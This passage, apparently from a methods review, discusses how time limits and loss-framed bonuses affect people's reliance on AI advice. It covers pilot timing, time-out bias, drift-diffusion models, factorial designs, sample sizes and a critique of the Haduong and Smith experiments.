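To choose the number of seconds, an experimenter first needs to know how long people take without a limit. A pilot should use the same items and the same kind of participants as the main study, and should time the first answer and the response to advice separately. Response times usually include a few very long ones, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, often describes them well. If *m* is the median time and *s* the standard deviation of the logarithms, the share of answers that would take longer than a limit *L* is

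1 − Φ(ln(*L*/*m*)/*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a median of 30 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Limit | Share of trials on which the limit binds |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 79% |
| 30 seconds | 50% |
| 45 seconds | 21% |
| 57 seconds | 10% |

A limit "binds" here when the participant would have taken longer without it. To make it bind on a quarter of trials, an experimenter can solve the formula for *L*, which gives 42 seconds. The 30-second limit Haduong and Smith used in 2025 would be strict for some tasks and generous for others.

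The share of time-outs will normally be smaller than the table suggests because people speed up. Kocher and colleagues set their limits 20% below the median times in their pilots, at 120 seconds for one block and 80 for the other. Participants cut their average total time from 246 seconds to 158 and missed an average of only 0.69 of 24 choices.

A limit can also affect people who would have met it anyway. In the experiment by Buser and colleagues, only 8% of puzzles took more than 60 seconds when there was no limit. A 60-second limit nevertheless made participants faster across the whole range of times, including on puzzles they would have finished within a minute. The countdown, which blinked red every second, may have contributed. Their results, adjusted for differences between people and puzzles, show what each limit did:

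| Limit | Puzzles solved | Average time per puzzle | Puzzles solved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 28.3 seconds | 2.46 |
| 60 seconds | 92% | 23.1 seconds | 2.68 |
| 25 seconds | 70% | 16.9 seconds | 2.66 |
| 15 seconds | 48% | 12.2 seconds | 2.51 |

Times from a pilot without a limit are only a starting point for choosing one. Researchers should then run a second pilot with two or three limits and record accuracy, speed and time-outs at each. Buser and colleagues ran two pilots of 40 people each, one to test the task and one to choose the limits. For research on advice, a limit as short as their 15 seconds would spoil too many first answers.

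Experimenters have to decide whether to show a countdown in the comparison condition. Kocher and colleagues gave their unhurried participants a time limit too, to keep the instructions the same, but set it at 420 seconds per block so that almost nobody ran out of time. Buser and colleagues replaced the countdown with the words "No Time Limit". If a visible countdown is itself stressful, showing one in both conditions isolates the effect of having less time, while showing it only in the hurried condition measures the combined effect of less time and the countdown.

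Participants also dislike tight limits, and some may quit an online study because of them. Buser and colleagues let people choose between solving puzzles without a limit for a starting sum of €10 and solving them within 15 seconds for €16. Judging by their earlier scores, 57% would have earned more with the limit, but only 16% chose it.

### Time-outs and selection

Many researchers drop the trials on which participants ran out of time. This can make time pressure appear to have an effect when nobody has changed their behaviour. Suppose an AI contradicts participants in 100 decisions. They make 80 of these quickly and follow the advice in 24 (30%), and they make 20 slowly and follow it in 2 (10%), so the true rate is 26%. Now the experimenter adds a time limit that cuts off the 20 slow decisions and has no other effect. If those trials are dropped, the rate becomes 24 out of 80, or 30%, and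 time pressure appears to have increased reliance on AI.

The software can also distort the result. The rate is 24% if it records the participant's first answer after a time-out, and 44% if it records the AI's answer. The same behaviour can therefore give a rate of 24%, 30% or 44%, depending on a rule that a reader could easily overlook.

People who run out of time also differ from those who don't. Kocher and colleagues showed this by having all their participants make one set of choices with tight time limits and a similar set without. Without the tight limits, the 90 people who ran out of time under pressure took an average of 324 seconds, compared with 221 for the others. They also chose better, with an average expected payoff of −€1.06 per choice compared with −€1.21. (The averages were negative because many of the gambles could only lose money.) Even under pressure, they did better on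 the early items, before time became scarce. Discarding these 90 people would have removed many of the most careful participants.

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people who had to decide quickly were more cooperative. Tinghög and colleagues argued in 2013 that others may have failed to reproduce this result because the original studies excluded about half of the participants for missing the time limit.

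Recent studies still drop time-outs. Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson (2025), in *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, gave people 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject a division of money. They dropped timed-out trials, which made up 6.7% of the 1.5-second trials and 0.1% of the 10-second trials, and removed 11 people who had timed out on more than a quarter of trials in either condition. They had registered these rules in advance. Doing so stops researchers from choosing exclusions to suit the result, but it does not make the remaining sample representative.

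The best remedy is to avoid losing answers, either with a soft deadline or with a limit that few people miss. If some decisions still time out, the researcher can calculate the result twice, first as if every missing decision had followed the advice and then as if none had. In the example, this gives a range of 24% to 44%. A study with 20% time-outs therefore can't detect a small change in reliance, but one with 2% might.

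Testing each person with and without the limit, as Kocher and colleagues did, also helps. If the same people made all the slow decisions in the example, the researcher can remove those people from both conditions. The rate is then 30% in both, so the false increase disappears, but the finding applies only to people who can keep up. Adjusting for personal characteristics helps much less. Kocher and colleagues measured reasoning ability, reasoning speed, confidence in coping with difficulties, gender and unhurried pace. Together with their other controls, these explained at most 14% of the variation in how well people chose under pressure.

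### Effects on risky choice without advice

Most of what researchers know about how time limits affect risky decisions comes from choices between sums of money, with no adviser involved. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest set of experiments, with about 1,700 participants. They chose between a certain gain and a 50% chance of a larger one, and between a certain loss and a 50% chance of a larger one. Some had to answer within seven seconds. Others had to wait before answering, for seven seconds in Sweden and the United States and 20 seconds in Austria. The table shows how often each group gambled.

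| Experiment | Participants | Gains: fast | Gains: delayed | Losses: fast | Losses: delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 200 | 64.6% | 73.0% | 43.3% | 34.7% |
| United States | 583 | 69.0% | 78.8% | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Austria, first | 320 | 45.3% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Austria, second | 606 | 59.5% | 59.4% | 45.3% | 39.5% |

Fast deciders gambled statistically significantly more on losses in all four experiments. They gambled less on gains in three experiments, though the evidence was strong only in the American one. There was no difference on gains in the second Austrian experiment, which also included mixed gambles, in which people could win €8 or lose between €2 and €10. Fast deciders accepted 51.5% of these and delayed deciders 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If haste made people more loss-averse, fast deciders should have accepted fewer.

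Selection is unlikely to explain the main result. Fast deciders missed only about 3.5% of the choices about losses. Even if they would have refused to gamble in all of these, their gambling rate would fall from 53% to about 51%, still well above the delayed group's 46%.

However, a difference between fast and delayed answers could come from either the deadline or the forced wait. The second Austrian experiment included a third group with no time constraint, which gambled on 45.4% of losses, almost exactly the rate of the fast group. The difference therefore came from the forced wait, which reduced gambling, and the deadline had no measurable effect. So experimenters who want to measure the effect of a deadline should compare it with unconstrained decisions.

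Two other studies made that comparison and found that time pressure reduced gambling on losses. In *Tempus fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) tested 176 people in one experiment and 95 in another, with a limit of four seconds. Time pressure had no effect on choices about gains but made people avoid risk more when they faced losses. With mixed gambles, it made them more averse to losses or more attracted to gains, depending on how the gamble was framed. Kocher and colleagues later reproduced part of this in their 379 participants, but the share of choices that avoided a conspicuous loss rose only from 53.6% to 54.8%.

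In the first experiment of the other study, by Wegier and Spaniol, 40 students read the probabilities and amounts on the screen, as in "$1.00 for sure or a 20% chance of $4.00". The personal limits reduced their average response time from 4.6 to 2.7 seconds. For losses, they took the risky option in 32% of choices under time pressure and 38% without it. For gains, they took it in 40% and 34%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

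In the second experiment, 49 students learned the odds by experience, pressing a button to sample outcomes from the risky option as often as they liked before choosing. Students under time pressure drew 8.6 samples on average, compared with 12.9 for the others, but Wegier and Spaniol found no overall effect on risk-taking. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The finding is still relevant to AI advice, because participants who see whether the AI was right after each item learn about its reliability in much the same way.

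Results conflict just as much in the wider literature. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, gave 38 students one, two or three seconds to choose between a small and a larger bet, with even chances of winning and losing. The students chose the larger bet most often when they had one second. Kocher and colleagues listed 15 earlier studies and checked each for two faults, a sample distorted by time-outs and a limit too weak to matter. Only one, by Busemeyer in 1985, was clearly free of both. Like Kirchler and colleagues, Busemeyer found that time pressure made people take fewer risks with gains and more with losses.

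Differences in design probably explain some of the disagreement. Kirchler and colleagues point out that *Tempus fugit* used smaller samples, shorter limits and more complicated gambles. But when they compared fast decisions with unconstrained ones, they found no change for losses, whereas the other two studies found a decrease. The comparison condition therefore explains only part of the conflict. An experimenter can't assume that a time limit will make people either more or less cautious.

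### Changed preferences or more errors

Haste can also change choices without changing what people want. In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp distinguish between a change in people's attitude to risk, a loss of consistency, and a switch to a different way of deciding. It is easy to mistake a loss of consistency for a change in attitude. Suppose people gamble in 70% of choices when they have time to think, and haste turns a fifth of their choices into coin flips. The rate falls to 66%, so they appear to have become more cautious.

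Kirchler and colleagues found clear signs of such errors. In each experiment, between 17% and 29% of the fast deciders were inconsistent, compared with between 3% and 15% of the delayed groups. For example, some chose a small certain gain over a gamble, but then chose the gamble over a larger certain gain. The researchers then fitted a model in which people value each option, misjudge it by a random amount and choose whichever seems better. Across all four experiments, the typical error under time pressure was about 40% larger for gains and about 30% larger for losses. The estimated attitudes to risk also differed between the fast and delayed groups, slightly for gains and more for losses.

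The American figures for losses support this conclusion without any model. Random choices can only move a group's gambling rate towards 50%, but the fast group gambled in 63% of choices and the delayed group in 54%. More random choices in the fast group can't explain that difference, so the two groups must have decided differently in some other way.

The same arithmetic applies to research on AI advice, where people usually switch to the AI's answer in well under half of disagreements. In the earlier invented example, RAIR was 20%, RSR was 90% and the switching rate was 15%. If a time limit turned a fifth of the final answers into coin flips, RAIR would rise to 26%, RSR would fall to 82% and the switching rate would rise to 22%. People would appear to rely on the AI almost 50% more, even though nobody had become more willing to trust it.

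Researchers can check for this with the cases that RAIR and RSR leave out, in which the AI agrees with the participant's first answer. People have little reason to change an answer that the AI has just confirmed. If participants chose a fifth of their final answers by coin flip, they would switch in about 10% of these cases, and researchers could use that rate to estimate how much of the extra switching is error. The check works only if participants must select a final answer. If their first answer stays selected, people in a hurry will tend to leave it there, and haste will make them seem to rely on the AI less.

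## Combining the time limit with the bonus

A short time limit and a deduction of money for errors may counteract each other rather than adding up, because the deduction gives people a reason to slow down and check, while the time limit makes them hurry. The combined effect on their use of advice could be larger than either effect alone, smaller, or close to zero.

A standard model of quick decisions, the drift-diffusion model, helps to explain why. It treats someone choosing between two answers as collecting small, unreliable pieces of evidence, each of which moves a running total towards one answer or the other. The person responds once the total reaches a threshold on either side. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. It is high when the evidence is clear or the person is paying close attention. Raising the threshold makes answers slower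 but more accurate, while raising the drift rate makes them faster and more accurate. According to Hübner and Schlösser (2010), people can meet a shorter deadline by lowering the threshold, but they make more errors as a result.

### Advice as a head start

Suppose the thresholds for the two answers lie at +*a* and −*a*, and the total normally starts at zero. One way to represent advice is to start the total at *x*, a little closer to the advised answer. If the person has no evidence of their own, the total wanders at random, and the chance that they end at the advised answer is

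(*x* + *a*) / 2*a*.

With a head start of 0.3, the chance is 60% when the threshold is 1.5 and 70% when it is 0.75. The same head start covers a fifth of the distance to the higher threshold and two fifths of the distance to the lower one. A deadline that lowers the threshold therefore raises reliance, and a penalty that raises the threshold reduces it. If the deadline halves the threshold and the penalty doubles it, the results are:

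| Condition | Threshold | Chance of following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 1.5 | 60% |
| Deadline only | 0.75 | 70% |
| Penalty only | 3 | 55% |
| Both pressures | 1.5 | 60% |

The effects of the two pressures cancel here, so an experimenter who compared only people under both pressures with people under neither would conclude that pressure has no effect. If the penalty raised the threshold by half instead of doubling it, the deadline would have the larger effect, and people under both pressures would follow the advice 63% of the time.

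These figures are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data on AI advice. They are based on the assumptions that the person has no evidence, that pressure leaves the head start unchanged, and that the threshold stays constant during a decision. Another assumption is that a model built for decisions lasting about a second applies to someone who spends half a minute on a hotel review. Two further assumptions matter more, because changing either one reverses the prediction.

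The first assumption is that advice acts as a head start. People might instead treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence and take it in gradually along with the rest, in which case advice would add to the drift. Advice that produces 60% agreement at a threshold of 1.5 would then produce only 55% at 0.75, because hurried people stop before it has had its full effect.

The second is that the head start favours the advice. In the judge-adviser procedure, participants commit to an answer before they see that the AI disagrees. If this commitment outweighs the advice, the total starts closer to their own answer. With *x* at −0.3, they switch 40% of the time at the higher threshold and 30% at the lower one, so a deadline reduces reliance. People may switch in only a minority of disagreements because of their own evidence or because their first answer has a head start. The prediction that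 haste increases reliance therefore applies better to people who see the advice before deciding than to participants in most experiments.

Most people also have some evidence. Suppose someone sees the advice first, with a head start of 0.3, and then examines the case at a drift rate of 0.5 towards the right answer (in units where the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time). The model gives these chances of ending at the advised answer:

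| | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | 88% | 84% |
| The advice is wrong | 26% | 53% |

If the advice is right half the time, lowering the threshold raises overall reliance from 57% to 69%. All of the increase comes from accepting wrong advice, because the hurried person no longer collects enough evidence to overcome the head start.

### Effects of penalties and deadlines on the threshold

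Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, tested whether penalties raise the threshold. In intervals of 8 to 12 seconds, 32 people named the ink colours of as many words as they could while ignoring the words' meanings. They gained 1 or 10 cents for each right answer and lost 1 or 10 cents for each wrong one. Larger penalties made people slower and more accurate, which corresponded to a higher threshold in the fitted model. Larger rewards made them faster without changing their accuracy, mainly through a higher drift rate but also through a lower threshold.

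Their explanation is that people try to earn as much as possible per second, less the cost of mental effort. Leaving effort aside, that rate is

(*R* × share right − *P* × share wrong) / time per answer,

where *R* is the reward for a right answer and *P* the penalty for a wrong one. Take someone who can answer in one second with 15% errors or in two seconds with 5% errors. With a reward and a penalty of 10 cents each, hasty answers earn 7 cents per second and careful ones 4.5. If the penalty rises to 50 cents, hasty answers earn 1 cent per second and careful ones 3.5.

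In this task, participants who slowed down earned less because they had time for fewer answers. Most studies of AI advice have a fixed number of items, so participants can use the whole time limit on each one without losing pay. In those studies, a deduction for errors may lead people to use nearly all the time available, and some to miss the deadline. Experimenters who combine the two pressures should compare time-outs between pay schemes before comparing reliance.

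In contrast, *Information Processing Under Reward Versus Under Punishment*, which fitted a related model to a perceptual task, reports that the threat of punishment lowered thresholds compared with the prospect of reward. Punishment also reduced the quality and quantity of the information people processed. This comparison of punishment with reward is closer to the difference between a loss-framed and a gain-framed bonus than Leng and colleagues' comparison of large penalties with small ones. A loss-framed bonus therefore may not make people more cautious.

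The evidence on deadlines fits the model better. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, Farashahi, Ting and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge whether there were more red or green dots, with deadlines between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds. Accuracy was about 62% at the shortest deadline and levelled off at about 78% at the longer ones. Even among answers that took the same time, people were less accurate under a tighter deadline, which a lower threshold can explain.

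However, a constant threshold does not explain why, under most of the deadlines, accuracy fell as the deadline approached, even though people had seen more dots by then. Models in which the threshold shrinks during the decision, or in which a growing sense of urgency pushes people to respond, fit the data better. If advice acts as a head start, a shrinking threshold would give it the most influence on people who are still undecided in the last few seconds.

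Farashahi and colleagues then replaced the deadline with a potential gain and loss that both shrank over time. People reached their best accuracy after about 1.25 seconds instead of 2.25, and at most rates of shrinking their accuracy no longer dropped towards the end. Shrinking stakes and a deadline therefore seem to work differently, so results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### Paying for speed and charging for errors

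Dambacher, Hübner and Schlösser (2011), in *Monetary Incentives in Speeded Perceptual Decision*, varied the penalties for errors and for slow answers separately. In the three experiments, summarised by Chiew and Braver (2011) in *Monetary incentives improve performance, sometimes*, participants had to respond to a central symbol and ignore the ones beside it, under short, medium and long deadlines. Real money improved performance compared with symbolic rewards when slow answers carried the heavier penalty, and also when there were no penalties and people earned money for fast, correct answers. When errors carried the heavier penalty, money brought no improvement, and one version of the paper's abstract reports that performance got worse.

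Dambacher and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to work out the best strategy when they have to be both fast and accurate. Combining a loss-framed bonus with a short time limit places similar demands on participants. Chiew and Braver object that two of the experiments used rewards and penalties together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They would test the two separately.

People may also care about errors more than their incentives give them reason to. Hübner, Druey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Overcoming One's Accuracy Bias*, had 249 people classify letters 640 times. A right answer earned up to 500 points, and fewer with every millisecond it took. Half the participants read that they earned points for speed, and the other half read that they began each trial with 500 points and lost some for slowness. Each half had four schemes for scoring errors.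 The harshest deducted up to 500 points for a slow error. The most lenient awarded points for fast errors, so a wrong answer after 200 milliseconds earned 400 points, while a right answer after 500 milliseconds earned 150.

Under the lenient scheme, an average participant could have more than doubled their score by answering at close to guessing speed. Some did, but most stayed fairly careful. The average error rate rose only from 9.5% under the harshest scheme to 18.6% under the most lenient, and the average response time fell from 443 to 412 milliseconds. Wording the pay as gains or losses had no overall effect on speed or errors. If participants in advice studies dislike being wrong to a similar degree, a small deduction may not make them much more cautious, and a time limit can still make them less so.

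### Choking and loss aversion

Pressure can also make people worse at a task they are trying hard to do well, which psychologists call choking. They offer two main explanations. According to distraction theory, worry takes attention away from the task. According to explicit monitoring theory, anxiety about failing makes people pay too much attention to steps they normally carry out automatically. Distraction seems the more likely problem for someone comparing an unfamiliar case with an AI's explanation, whereas either might affect an experienced radiologist.

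In the drift-diffusion model, distraction would lower the drift rate. If worry cuts the earlier person's drift rate from 0.5 to 0.2, while their head start stays at 0.3 and their threshold at 1.5, they follow right advice 73% of the time instead of 88%, and wrong advice 45% instead of 26%. Their overall reliance barely changes, from 57% to 59%, although their judgment is much worse. Response times can help distinguish a lower threshold from a lower drift rate, because the first makes people faster and the second makes them slower.

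Essl and Jaussi (2017), in *Choking under time pressure*, looked for choking in an experiment that combined a deadline with a loss-framed payment. Students counted the zeros in 20 tables of zeros and ones. Some could earn a bonus of five points by answering within 10 seconds, while others started with a higher rate of pay and lost five points, a malus, if they took longer. The two contracts were payoff-equivalent:

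| Answer | Within 10 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15 points | 10 points |
| Wrong | 6 points | 1 point |

Nobody could spend more than 20 seconds on a table. A final test offered six gambles, each with an even chance of winning 6 Swiss francs or losing between 2 and 7. Essl and Jaussi classed people as strongly loss-averse if they refused gambles in which the possible loss was well below the possible gain. They recruited 69 students and excluded five whose choices in this test were inconsistent. The working-paper version by Essl and Jaussi, part of a University of Bern thesis, gives these averages for the remaining 64:

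| Group | People | Points (maximum 300) | Answers within 10 seconds (of 20) | Right answers (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malus, strongly loss-averse | 13 | 225 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| Malus, others | 17 | 272 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| Bonus, strongly loss-averse | 14 | 268 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Bonus, others | 20 | 264 | 16.8 | 17.8 |

Earnings did not differ clearly between the two contracts overall (p = 0.21), but strongly loss-averse students earned less under the malus than under the bonus (p = 0.049). Essl and Jaussi also estimated the effect at each level of loss aversion, adjusting for performance in a practice round. They estimated that the malus raised earnings by about 2.0 points per table for someone who refused one gamble and lowered them by about 2.3 for someone who refused five.

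This is suggestive, but the main result depends on 13 people whose scores varied far more than those of the other groups. They took the gamble test after the task, so a bad experience with the malus could have made them refuse more gambles. The evidence for choking is also weaker on accuracy than on speed. The share of answers that strongly loss-averse students got right was not clearly lower under the malus than in practice. Their disadvantage in right answers was not statistically significant after adjusting for practice scores and personal characteristics, and the published abstract mentions only their slower replies and missed deadlines. De Quidt and colleagues used a much larger sample with no tight deadline for each item, and found no harm from penalty wording among the most loss-averse workers.

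The design also differs from the method that advice researchers use. The malus penalized slowness, so the deadline and the deduction both pushed people to hurry, yet the most loss-averse students became slower. A deduction for errors would have given them a reason to slow down even without choking. Because both contracts included the deadline, Essl and Jaussi could not measure the effect of time pressure by itself, as they acknowledge. They cite an experiment by Bracha and Fershtman in which time pressure lowered success rates in tournaments but not among people paid per piece of work, so the effect of a deadline can depend on the pay scheme.

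### Letting people choose the time pressure

Loss framing can also change who works under a deadline. De Paola, Gioia and Pupo (2020), in *Selection and Incentives under Time Pressure*, studied 185 Italian law students in an economics exam whose marks counted towards their grade. In the first part, students had 12 minutes for one set of six questions and six minutes for an equally difficult set. They did worse with less time, and the most risk-averse students' performance fell most.

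For the second part, students chose between answering 12 questions in 24 minutes and answering them in 12 minutes for 25% more marks. Students gained from the shorter time only if hurrying made them lose less than a fifth of the marks they would have earned in 24 minutes. One group read a bonus wording, in which they had 24 minutes and could earn extra marks by giving up 12 minutes. The other read a penalty wording, in which they had 12 minutes and could get 12 more by giving up marks. The consequences were identical, but more students chose the shorter time under the penalty wording. This shift was large among the most risk-averse students and absent among the least risk-averse. Risk-averse students who chose the shorter time under the penalty wording also performed worse than similar students who chose it under the bonus wording.

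The penalty wording presented the short deadline as the starting position, which may have mattered as much as the mention of a loss. De Paola and colleagues tried to limit this by asking both groups to press one of two buttons, so that neither choice was automatic. Experimenters who study reliance should assign the time limit at random. Online participants can still quit after being assigned, so measuring their risk aversion before the task would help show whether loss wording changes who stays under time pressure.

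### The four-cell design

To separate the effects of the two pressures, an experimenter needs a factorial design, which runs every combination of treatments. With two pay schemes and two time conditions there are four cells:

| | No time limit | Short time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus framed as a gain | A | B |
| Loss-framed bonus | C | D |

The two bonuses should be payoff-equivalent, and a time-out should cost the same under both. If the letters stand for switching rates, the time limit by itself changes reliance by B − A and the loss framing by C − A. The interaction is

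(D − C) − (B − A),

which measures how much the effect of the time limit changes when the bonus is loss-framed. It is zero if the two effects simply add up. Comparing D with A gives the total effect of both pressures but doesn't show which one produced it. Haduong and Smith's 2025 experiment had no cell D, so it cannot test the claim that Jinks and Volosiuk credit to them.

An interaction in percentage points can arise even if neither pressure changes how people respond to the other. In the earlier illustration, the deadline halved the threshold with or without the penalty, but it raised reliance by 10 points without the penalty and by 5 with it. The formula gives an interaction of −5 points only because a head start matters less when the threshold is high. Researchers should decide in advance whether they want to explain switching rates or the process behind them, and they need response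 times to explain the process.

If a pilot shows that the loss-framed bonus has no effect on speed or accuracy, a stronger contrast may be more useful than a larger sample. *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes* describes a task in which the reward for a right answer shrank with time, for example from 10 cents at one point to 5 cents later. The experimenters charged 4 cents for an error in one condition and much more in the other. An advice study could likewise keep the time limit fixed and vary the size of the deduction instead of the wording.

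### Sample size

Suppose an experimenter expects a time limit to raise switching from 12% to 17%. For a comparison of two groups with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of people per group is

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two switching rates, *m* is the number of decisions per person, and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in decisions that comes from stable differences between people. Without such differences, each group would need about 775 decisions. With 16 decisions per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each group needs 2.5 times as many, about 1,936 decisions. That requires 121 people per group, or 242 people in total.

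All 16 decisions must be disagreements with the AI, so if people and the AI disagree on half the items, each participant needs about 32 items. Doubling the number of disagreements to 32 would reduce each group only to about 99 people, since each further decision by the same person adds less information. An experimenter interested only in wrong advice would have about eight relevant decisions per person and need about 165 people per group to detect the same five-point rise.

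Detecting an interaction takes far more people because the estimate combines the sampling error of four cells instead of two. An interaction of five points requires about 242 people per cell, or 968 in total, four times as many as the simple comparison. An interaction of 2.5 points requires nearly 3,900 in total. Hübner and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized main effects, the average effects of wording and error costs. They found no clear interaction between the two in overall speed or errors, but they could easily have missed a modest one with that sample.

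Researchers can reduce these numbers by giving each participant one block with the time limit and one without, keeping each person's pay wording the same in both. Stable differences between people then cancel out. Under the same assumptions, with 16 disagreements in each block, a five-point interaction requires about 175 people in total if the time limit affects everyone equally. If its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the total rises to about 300, still less than a third of 968.

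However, when each participant completes both blocks, the first can influence the second. Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020), in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, found that people choosing repeatedly between lotteries tend to learn a default from their own past choices. Someone who accepts the AI's answers in a hurried block might keep accepting them when there is time to check. Half the participants should therefore start with the time limit and half without it. The experimenter should also report the first blocks separately, since no earlier block can have influenced them.

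## The experiments behind the claim that the method increases reliance on AI

In October 2024, Haduong and Smith posted a paper, claiming in its subtitle that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. Two months later, Jinks and Volosiuk cited it as demonstrating that time pressure and monetary framing together increase reliance on AI. In 2025, Haduong and Smith revised the paper around a new, larger experiment, in which pressure mostly made people use the AI's advice less effectively.

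### Two experiments without a time limit

In the 2024 experiments, crowd workers judged hotel reviews for either fixed pay or a loss-framed bonus. Participants in the first experiment saw only the AI's answer, while those in the second also saw an explanation of it. Haduong and Smith recorded how often people changed their answers after the advice:

| Experiment | Participants | Answers changed, fixed pay | Answers changed, loss-framed bonus |
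|---|---|---|---|
| First, without explanations | 85 | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| Second, with explanations | 76 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Each review had only two possible answers, so people who changed theirs after the AI disagreed were switching to the AI's answer. The share of changed answers is therefore a rough measure of reliance. Over 16 reviews, the loss-framed bonus was associated with about 0.8 more changed answers per person in the first experiment and about 0.2 fewer in the second.

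Both differences could be due to chance. If everyone judged 16 reviews, the pay groups were about equal in size, and answers from the same person were as similar as in the earlier sample-size example (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the rise of 4.7 percentage points in the first experiment has a standard error of about 3 points. The average rise across the two experiments is 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 6 under the same assumptions. That interval includes both no effect of loss-framed pay on reliance and an effect large enough to be useful. The explanations might have cancelled an effect that occurs without them, but the experiments are too small to establish that their results really differ.

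Haduong and Smith also reported higher RAIR in the high-stakes block of the first experiment, where the advertised deduction was $0.80 per error. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023. This correlation is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the high-stakes block exceeds one from the other block, minus the chance of the reverse. If there are no ties, the high-stakes score would be higher in about 51% of pairs.

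These two figures are hard to reconcile. A rank test comparing groups of 40 and 45 people would ordinarily give such a small effect a p-value above 0.8, and comparing the 45 people on performance pay with themselves would give a similar value. Haduong and Smith may have calculated the two figures from different data, or one of them may be a misprint. The p-value alone is weak support for the claim that pressure improved anything.

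Accuracy did not change either, so any gain from accepting more good advice was too small to detect or was cancelled by accepting more bad advice. Haduong and Smith also rejected about 75% of submissions, leaving 161 people in the analysis out of roughly 640, which adds to the doubt.

Haduong and Smith proposed that future work add time pressure to the monetary pressure, but they had no data on the combination. They cited a 2024 study of AI advice under time pressure by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*.

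### The 2025 experiment

For the revision, Haduong and Smith recruited 302 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. Haduong (2025), in *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the same experiment. Each participant judged eight reviews in each of three conditions, in random order:

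| Condition | Right answer | Wrong answer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Earns $0.50 | No deduction | None |
| Penalty | Earns $0.50 | Loses $0.80 | None |
| Time limit | Earns a bonus if given in time | No deduction | 30 seconds |

No condition combined the deduction with the time limit.

Participants were also divided into three groups that received different explanations with the advice. One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlighting, produced with a method called LIME, on the words that had most influenced the AI. The third read a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The AI that classified the reviews was a much simpler program than ChatGPT. Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT that AI's answer and asked for reasons why the review was genuine or deceptive, so ChatGPT justified the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

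The effects of pressure depended on the explanation. Compared with the baseline for the same group, Haduong and Smith described these changes:

| Explanation | Penalty: RAIR | Penalty: RSR | Time limit: RAIR | Time limit: RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Lower | Little change | Lower |
| Highlighted words | Higher | Little change | Lower | Lower |
| Written by ChatGPT | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

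Only the highlighting group improved under the penalty, accepting more good advice without accepting more bad advice. But highlighting had reduced RAIR at baseline, and the penalty did not raise the group's RAIR above the baseline level of people who saw no explanation.

Haduong and Smith had expected the penalty to improve appropriate reliance, and they concluded that it didn't. They had expected the time limit to make it worse, and the results mostly agree with that. How strongly they agree is less clear, because all the statistically significant comparisons between pressure conditions came from the group with written explanations:

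| Comparison with baseline, written explanations | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| RSR, penalty | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| RSR, time limit | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| RAIR, time limit | 0.009 | 0.028 |

Running many tests tends to produce some significant differences by chance, and the correction accounts for this. The corrected p-values are consistent with correcting for three comparisons within one explanation group. Each measure had nine comparisons across the three groups, and correcting for all nine would leave only the p-value for the effect of the time limit on RSR below 0.05 (at about 0.027).

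The two RSR comparisons also share the same no-pressure baseline. People who read written explanations did unusually well without pressure, and both pressures removed their advantage. Perhaps pressure stopped them from reading the explanations closely. Haduong and Smith suspect that the penalty made them more sceptical of explanations that sounded generic. But if the baseline score was high partly by chance, both pressures would look harmful even if they had no effect.

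Haduong and Smith also fitted a statistical model to the data from all 302 people. They estimated that pressure lowered RSR by about 15% and final accuracy by about 3%, and they found no clear effect on RAIR. The results list only one coefficient for pressure, although there were three conditions, so the model must have either merged the penalty and the time limit or treated the conditions as steps on a scale, with the time limit as more of the same pressure. Either way, the model can't separate the effects of the two pressures.

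The explanations also have a single coefficient, which is negative for RSR and accuracy even though the direct comparisons favoured the written explanations. The software may have numbered the three groups alphabetically, with "GenAI" (the written explanations) first and "NoXAI" (no explanation) last. A negative coefficient would then favour written explanations.

Whether the effect on RSR counts as credible also depends on the width of the interval. Haduong and Smith counted an effect as credible if a 97% interval, the range that holds 97% of the estimated probability, excluded zero. But they label their reported bounds 3% and 97%, which makes a 94% interval, and the widths of the intervals are consistent with that. For RSR, the reported interval for the pressure coefficient runs from −0.331 to −0.015. A true 97% interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.01, which includes zero. For the effect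 on accuracy, a 97% interval would still exclude zero.

In the published figures, the time limit reduced accuracy slightly and the penalty left it unchanged:

| Condition | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
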